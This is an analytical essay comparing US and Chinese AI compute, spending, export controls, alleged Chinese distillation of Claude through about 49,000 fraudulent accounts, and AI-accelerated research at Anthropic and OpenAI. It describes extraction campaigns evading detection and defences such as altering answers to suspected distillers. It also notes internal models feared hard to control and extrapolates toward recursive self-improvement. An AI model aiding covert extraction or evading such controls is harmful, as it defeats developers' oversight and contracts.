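Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Nvidia makes more chips, and its chips are faster. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by their speed and estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate for Huawei, in which it produces 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States.

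Manufacturing is one limit. A Chinese company, SMIC, makes most of Huawei's processors on production lines a generation or more behind those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. US controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC can fit fewer transistors into the same area. Many of its chips are also faulty, especially large AI chips, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In 2025, SMIC could also make more money from small phone processors than from AI chips.

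Memory is an even tighter limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia should get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly 3 times. Together, these ratios mean that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028.

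The same multiplication for 2026 gives Nvidia roughly a 200-fold advantage, far more than the 25-fold advantage that Somala and Bye report. This is probably because the memory ratio counts only memory made in China, while Huawei still has some foreign memory. The difference also shows how much Huawei depends on imports. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

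Huawei's main strategy is to connect more chips, since a large cluster can make up for slow ones. Its newest clusters link 15,488 chips by optical cable, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Larger clusters use more electricity, but China has plenty of it. Huawei also plans to stack circuits vertically to fit more transistors into a given area, but the first Ascend chip made this way isn't due until 2030.

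DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). In its projection for Horinger, Epoch assumes that a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, less than the older 910C. By that measure, DeepSeek would gain computing power equal to about 80,000 H100s, four times what Liang said it had in May and about as much as Horinger has now.

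DeepSeek wants these chips for inference, not training. In December it said that some Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Inference is easier than training on an unfamiliar chip because each copy of a model needs relatively few chips and a failure interrupts only some users, while a fault during training can stop thousands of chips at once. Moving inference to Huawei's chips also leaves DeepSeek more Nvidia chips for research. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will train on Western chips whenever they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some training has nevertheless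 begun to move to Chinese chips.

Alibaba's new Zhenwu V900 is three times as powerful as the chip it replaces and can train models with a trillion parameters, the company told Yicai Global. Mass production starts in early 2027. Alibaba will use the chip in its own data centres, where it could eventually make up part of the 20 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2032. If a Chinese factory makes the V900, Alibaba will compete with Huawei for scarce production lines and memory.

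### What each side spends

American companies also spend far more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, the four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion, though some of it has nothing to do with AI.

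The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level (*China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026). The 13 companies include Alibaba, whose capital spending was about $10 billion in the second quarter, and Tencent. They can't include ByteDance, which is unlisted and publishes few figures. Everlyn and colleagues report that one large Chinese cloud company leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, and their description suggests it is ByteDance. China's total spending is therefore higher than $139 billion, perhaps considerably.

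*US vs China*, an anonymous website that draws on Stanford HAI's report, shows a much wider gap, with private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures count money that investors put into AI companies, such as a venture capital round for OpenAI, but not what established companies spend from their own revenue. Rhodium's figures imply that the 13 listed companies spent nearly $70 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than five times Stanford's total for all of China.

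The measure leaves out Amazon's and Google's own spending too, but it distorts the Chinese figure more. Two of the three leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, grew by raising money from investors. In China, much of the spending comes from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and until 2026 its founder's hedge fund financed DeepSeek. The measure also omits state support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's spread of open models as a strategy that the state backs with policy and capital.

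China may struggle to keep up even its present pace. Revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending, and all Chinese AI models earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the companies to people on a treadmill that is speeding up. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run.

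### Do export controls explain the gap?

China's disadvantage varies a great deal with what one compares.

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity for all uses, end of 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| AI infrastructure spending in 2026 | $700 to 930 billion, implied by Rhodium | $139 billion | 5 to 7 |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022, share of the world's | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
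| Colossus 2 and Horinger, H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | 25 |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek, B300-equivalents | 1.8 million | Under 50,000 | Over 36 |

China does best in buildings and electricity, which export controls don't limit, and badly in making chips, which the controls affect most directly. That pattern supports the view that the controls work. According to Feith, leaders of Chinese companies including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named chips as the main constraint. China's intelligence ministry reportedly treats getting around the controls as a national priority, which suggests that domestic chips are not good enough.

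Defenders of the export controls also point to how much computing power China could gain by buying chips without them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as the country could make itself in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million would give China more than it could make until 2028 or 2029.

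But the controls cannot explain how the American lead began, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the first ones took effect. On Epoch's scale, the lead then shrank from as much as 14 months to about five in July 2026, with controls in force throughout. They may still have stopped China from catching up completely, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

A lack of money could instead explain why China has fewer chips. If export controls were the main obstacle, China's share of the world's chips should be well below its share of the spending, but China lags about as far behind in both. The comparison is rough, because it sets one year's spending against chips bought over several years, many of them smuggled. Chinese companies would also spend more if they could buy better chips. Liang doubted he could find enough chips to spend all the money he had raised.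 The H200 licences offer a partial test. If Nvidia fills the orders and Chinese companies still buy far less than American ones, a lack of money or pressure from Beijing is probably holding them back.

Critics of the controls also argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that efficiency is more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, largely out of necessity. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) attributes part of the difference between the two countries' strategies to the controls. Epoch's figures for 2025 fit the efficiency argument. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same training compute, but Alibaba's model scored nearly 6 points higher, equal to about five months of progress at the recent American pace.

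But gpt-oss-120b was a free model, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into it. GPT-5 was far more efficient than Grok 4, even though OpenAI wasn't short of chips by Chinese standards. The chip shortage hasn't made every Chinese model efficient either, since Kimi K3 reasoned less efficiently than its American rivals. DeepSeek also publishes many of its efficient methods, and an American laboratory that adopts them can use them on far more chips.

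The controls may also have helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. In August 2025, Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20 chips in China that quarter. The same month, a Huawei executive said Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later Huawei shelved its overseas sales of AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home. The controls gave it customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia, but they deny it the machines and memory it needs to supply them. If Epoch's projection of 1 percent for 2028 is right, Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia even as it grows quickly.

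The controls probably explain a good part of the gap in chips, but China is less far behind in models than in computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a sevenfold shortage puts China about 20 months behind the United States in computing power, while its best models are perhaps six to nine months behind. Better methods probably account for some of the difference, and what Chinese developers learn from American models may account for much of the rest.

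## How much Chinese models owe to US ones

Chinese laboratories have trained models on text that American models wrote, and some of their researchers have published papers about doing so. People disagree about how much this helped. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale copying is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American companies can see what users ask their models, but not how the answers later affect another developer's model.

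### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the modern form in 2015 as a way to make a small model do most of what a large one can. Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its complaint about three Chinese companies. scaling01 thinks Claude Fable 5 is probably a distilled version of Mythos Preview.

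A company that owns the teacher can copy more than its words. The student can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, by minimising:

loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. An outside customer usually gets only the finished text, and therefore has to set p to 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all the others. This is the same as ordinary training on machine-written text.

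A student model can still learn a lot from text alone. It can learn what good work looks like from the teacher's finished answers, and how to produce it from written-out reasoning. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the better ones more likely. With grading, a student can sometimes overtake its teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

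DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in January 2025, when it distilled R1 into smaller open models. After training on about 800,000 examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved only 47 percent. R1 solved 79.8 percent. The distilled model also beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

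R1 was about twenty times the size of that student. A laboratory training a flagship with trillions of parameters probably gains less from a teacher, because a large model can learn more from its own attempts. The laboratory still needs the chips to pretrain the model. A student also can't learn what its teacher doesn't output, such as reasoning the developer hides or answers the teacher refuses to give.

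### What Anthropic and OpenAI observed

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and was getting better at avoiding detection, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic published figures for three companies. In June it also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a letter to two senators, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Google and xAI have made similar accusations, Mahmood (2026) told Congress.

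| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, at least | What the requests were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

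Anthropic says these exchanges came from about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It found shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also matched details of other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, as any keen customer might. But Anthropic says these accounts also sent tens of thousands of variations on one narrow request, which few customers do.

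This is fairly direct evidence that the laboratories were collecting training data, although nobody outside Anthropic can check the logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, treats the counts as unverified allegations by Anthropic. Anthropic competes with the four companies and used its February post to argue for export controls.

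Anthropic also claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on what the laboratories extracted. This is an inference, and the number of exchanges with Claude does little to support it. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, but its M3 scored 13 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison is rough, because the counts leave out exchanges with other models and M3 may have scored lower for unrelated reasons.

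The amount of text is also small compared with the amount used in pretraining. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion or so that Alibaba apparently used for Qwen3-235B. Post-training needs much less text, so these exchanges could have made a difference there.

Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence of the practice because they don't require trusting an American company's logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o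 to write training material for smaller Qwen models. None of this shows how much output from US models went into the Chinese flagship models.

### Washington's case against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He called the copying large-scale and covert, Reuters reports in *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand to get around export controls, as Park (2026) reports in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*.

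Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Pretraining a model as large as K3 would normally take longer than that, so Fable's answers probably affected only K3's post-training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier. If Kratsios is right about the servers, better chips also explain part of K3's performance, so distillation explains less of it.

K3's test results are ambiguous too. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 beat Fable at building web pages, which a model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to do. But a model that learned from several others, or from another model's grades of its answers, might.

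K3's poor hacking scores, however, suggest that it did learn from Claude, according to The Decoder, because a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced attacks. But in September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Z.ai's model can hardly have learned to do this mainly from public American models that refuse to demonstrate such attacks.

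In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through distillation. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, neither of which measures how much distillation improved the models.

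Some details in the advisory are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions of its models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may use freely under OpenAI's licence.

The joint report that two House committees published on 20 November reaches a stronger conclusion. Its Finding 3 is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. The committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The advisories included the one from September, so the report is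 only partly independent of it. The classified material may contain better evidence, but the public can't assess it.

### The replies

In July, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the accusation against Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, as Georgetown's CSET points out in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distilled only their own models. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the papers in which Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, describe using OpenAI's models.

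After the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

The companies have said less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Moonshot had not answered Kratsios when Park wrote. DeepSeek said in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any company that trains on the recent web, including American ones, has the same problem.

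Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the output to build competing models, so the dispute is largely about broken contracts and fake accounts. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments.

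### Other reasons for catching up

A follower has an easier job than a leader, even if it doesn't copy the leader's outputs. When OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, every other laboratory learned that long written reasoning was worth pursuing, and none of them had to test the ideas OpenAI had tried and dropped.

Published research spreads the methods as well. Five days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers in Hong Kong reported that long reasoning could also emerge in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems.

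Chinese laboratories have also contributed methods of their own. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, is one. Another is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score r. The training signal for answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

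Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO gives each right answer a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely. The usual method needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should do, and GRPO does not need one.

DeepSeek used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, on problems whose answers a computer could check, without giving it worked solutions from a teacher model. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its base model, V3, may have absorbed some of ChatGPT's writing from the web, but distillation probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

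Moonshot's best-known method is MuonClip, which it used to train Kimi K2 in 2025. MuonClip builds on Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024. Moonshot found that Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard rule, but that some internal values could grow out of control in large models. MuonClip shrinks the weights responsible whenever those values pass a limit. With this change, Moonshot made Muon work at a much larger scale, training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden failures that can ruin a long run.

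Training aimed at public benchmarks could make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Kratsios argued in an April memo that distillation similarly lets companies release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Benchmark training and distillation are hard to separate, because a company can ask an American model to write practice questions that resemble a public test.

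### The speed-up in late 2025

scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation in the Artificial Analysis index. If Chinese laboratories began distilling on a large scale at some point, their scores should have started rising faster soon afterwards. scaling01 found that since some time between August and October 2025, they had improved faster than American laboratories, even though the Americans had more computing power and better models to help with research.

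One objection is that scores rise more slowly near the top of a scale. scaling01 therefore converted each score s to ln(s / (100 − s)), so that a rise from 80 to 90 counts twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher speeds than the American laboratories.

scaling01 nevertheless doesn't consider this a particularly good way to date the start of distillation. Catching up is easier than leading, and developers can train for the skills that the index tests. The comparison also picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, whose bets may simply have paid off. scaling01 also suspects that American companies were holding back their best models by the summer of 2026, which would make Chinese progress look faster by comparison.

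The dates also make it hard to believe that distillation was the main cause throughout. American agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, almost a year before the speed-up. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's capability chart, the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching-up therefore came before the period for which the agencies describe organised distillation. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, however, and SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

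### What China would lose without access

Cutting off access would not take away anything Chinese models have already learned. Chinese laboratories would keep the answers they had collected, and they could train other models on the output of their own best ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. They could also keep learning from American open-weight models and from AI-written text on the web.

Without American models, Chinese companies would mainly lose a source of new examples and grades from models better than their own. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check the answers, so a laboratory can use more chips in place of a better model. For a business report or a long piece of research, somebody has to judge the quality, and Liang already sees a shortage of such expert labelling as DeepSeek's main weakness in post-training. Chinese companies would need more of that labelling,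 and they would probably fall further behind in work of this kind first.

Nobody can reliably estimate how many months of progress Chinese models owe to US ones. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without outputs from US models, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do that for their flagship models.

### The measures of 2026

So far, the American companies have provided most of the defence against distillation. Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened identity checks for some types of account and began sharing information with other laboratories. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. In September the three agencies recommended much the same measures to everyone, including subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers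 could also harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

The government has relied more on pressure. The State Department started a diplomatic campaign in April. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) pointed out that export controls still did not cover unauthorised distillation in June. By July Washington was threatening investigations and sanctions, while Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In November the House committees recommended stronger defences and penalties for illicit extraction.

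American models then pulled further ahead. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) linked a possible nine-month lag to export controls, the state of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation. But the gap would have grown even without the crackdown, because Anthropic and OpenAI released much better models. Artificial Analysis also made its tests harder, which widened the gap on its index. And Chinese companies could have trained their autumn models partly on answers they had collected before September.

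MiniMax's progress casts doubt on whether the measures worked. Anthropic exposed its campaign in February, and the agencies named it again in September, but in December its M4 still scored far higher than M3. The improvement may have come from M4's size or from data MiniMax already had, but if MiniMax did lose access to Claude, that had not stopped it from improving.

If the measures were working, Chinese models should have lost the most ground in the skills their developers had been copying, mainly coding and tool use. The October results were mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on changes to real software projects, but it led every model on command-line work. It also trailed by a wide margin on scientific research tasks and academic questions, which Anthropic had not listed among Moonshot's main targets.

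## Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

The scores and rankings so far cover only models that outsiders could test. Anthropic and OpenAI have also built models that they may never sell. If those models speed up the research behind the next ones, the American lead is larger than it appears from the released models, and it may be growing.

### How a delay changes the lag

The example with the clearest dates is still Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The public got a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after the staff got Mythos Preview. scaling01, who took the February date from Anthropic's documentation, warns that the early version may differ from the one Anthropic announced.

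The general correction for such delays is:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

By scaling01's July forecast, Moonshot should match Mythos Preview's score around 23 December 2026. If it released such a model that day, its lag would depend on which American date one counted from:

| Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 6.5 months |
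| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 8.6 months |
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | 9.9 months |

If Moonshot's staff had also used their model for six weeks before releasing it, the last figure would fall to 8.5 months.

How long Chinese laboratories hold finished models before releasing them is much harder to establish. Alibaba said on 22 September that Qwen 4 was still in training and launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, so it held the finished model for at most eight weeks, and probably much less. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash more than two months after the date Liang had suggested for V4's successor, but the model may not have been finished earlier. The month that scaling01 adds for more thorough American safety testing is a guess, and these dates neither confirm it nor rule it out.

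### What Anthropic and OpenAI have kept back

In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

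An unreleased model can be only slightly better than the one on sale. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare Model 2 and another unreleased model with public Claude models of the same dates. The unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year.

OpenAI slowed the release of a more important model, GPT-6 Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. Two weeks later the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay supports scaling01's suspicion in July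 that American companies had better models than the ones Kimi K3 was competing with.

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could ever safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The worry is probably widespread, since so many sources at two rival companies describe it. But the sources are anonymous, and a model can be hard to control without being far ahead of the public ones, so we can infer little from the report about how far ahead the unreleased models are.

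A mathematical result gives firmer evidence of what OpenAI could do internally. On 8 September the company published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, though credit for the method is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) infers from the labels on an OpenAI chart that the agents ran on GPT-6.2 Astra or on an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, OpenAI was using that pretrained model about two months before the public could.

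Those agents did about as much work as one agent running continuously for 100 years. Few customers could afford that even with the same model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as their customers. A laboratory's internal advantage therefore comes from its chips as well as its unreleased models.

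### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

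METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

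The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, rather than 80 percent of all progress. If Anthropic's pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would still be about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

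Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speed-up as a threshold for extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic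 risks from the models of mid-July were low but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A speed-up or a late arrival

Anthropic's scores could have risen faster for reasons other than AI-assisted research. In November, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. On this view, each company sped up once, and the index gives no reason to expect another doubling.

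METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its case that AI contributed rests mainly on what happened afterwards, and most of that evidence is redacted. Mowshowitz says a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace could explain the data from public models alone, but the scores of internal models make that harder to believe. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay thinks a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

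METR's separate capability update covers only public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of development. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI's leaders want to use in setting limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

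gw has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods people had developed in the meantime and used chips it had already accumulated. AI need not have sped up the research at all. A backlog like that would eventually run out, so the next year or so of data should help to separate the two explanations.

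Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. At 14 points a year, that difference is about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he also published Anthropic's own loss curve. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

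Outsiders also cannot place Chinese models on OpenAI's curve, because the test text is private. OpenAI could run the test on Chinese models whose developers publish the pretrained weights.

### How a lead could compound

Recursive self-improvement would favour the laboratory that starts with the best model. More chips would help in every round, because they run both the AI systems doing the research and the experiments.

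In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI must be helping if METR's twofold estimate is right. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each provided half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the total. If compute provided a third, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.

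Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment chips matter equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if the number of chips stays the same. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

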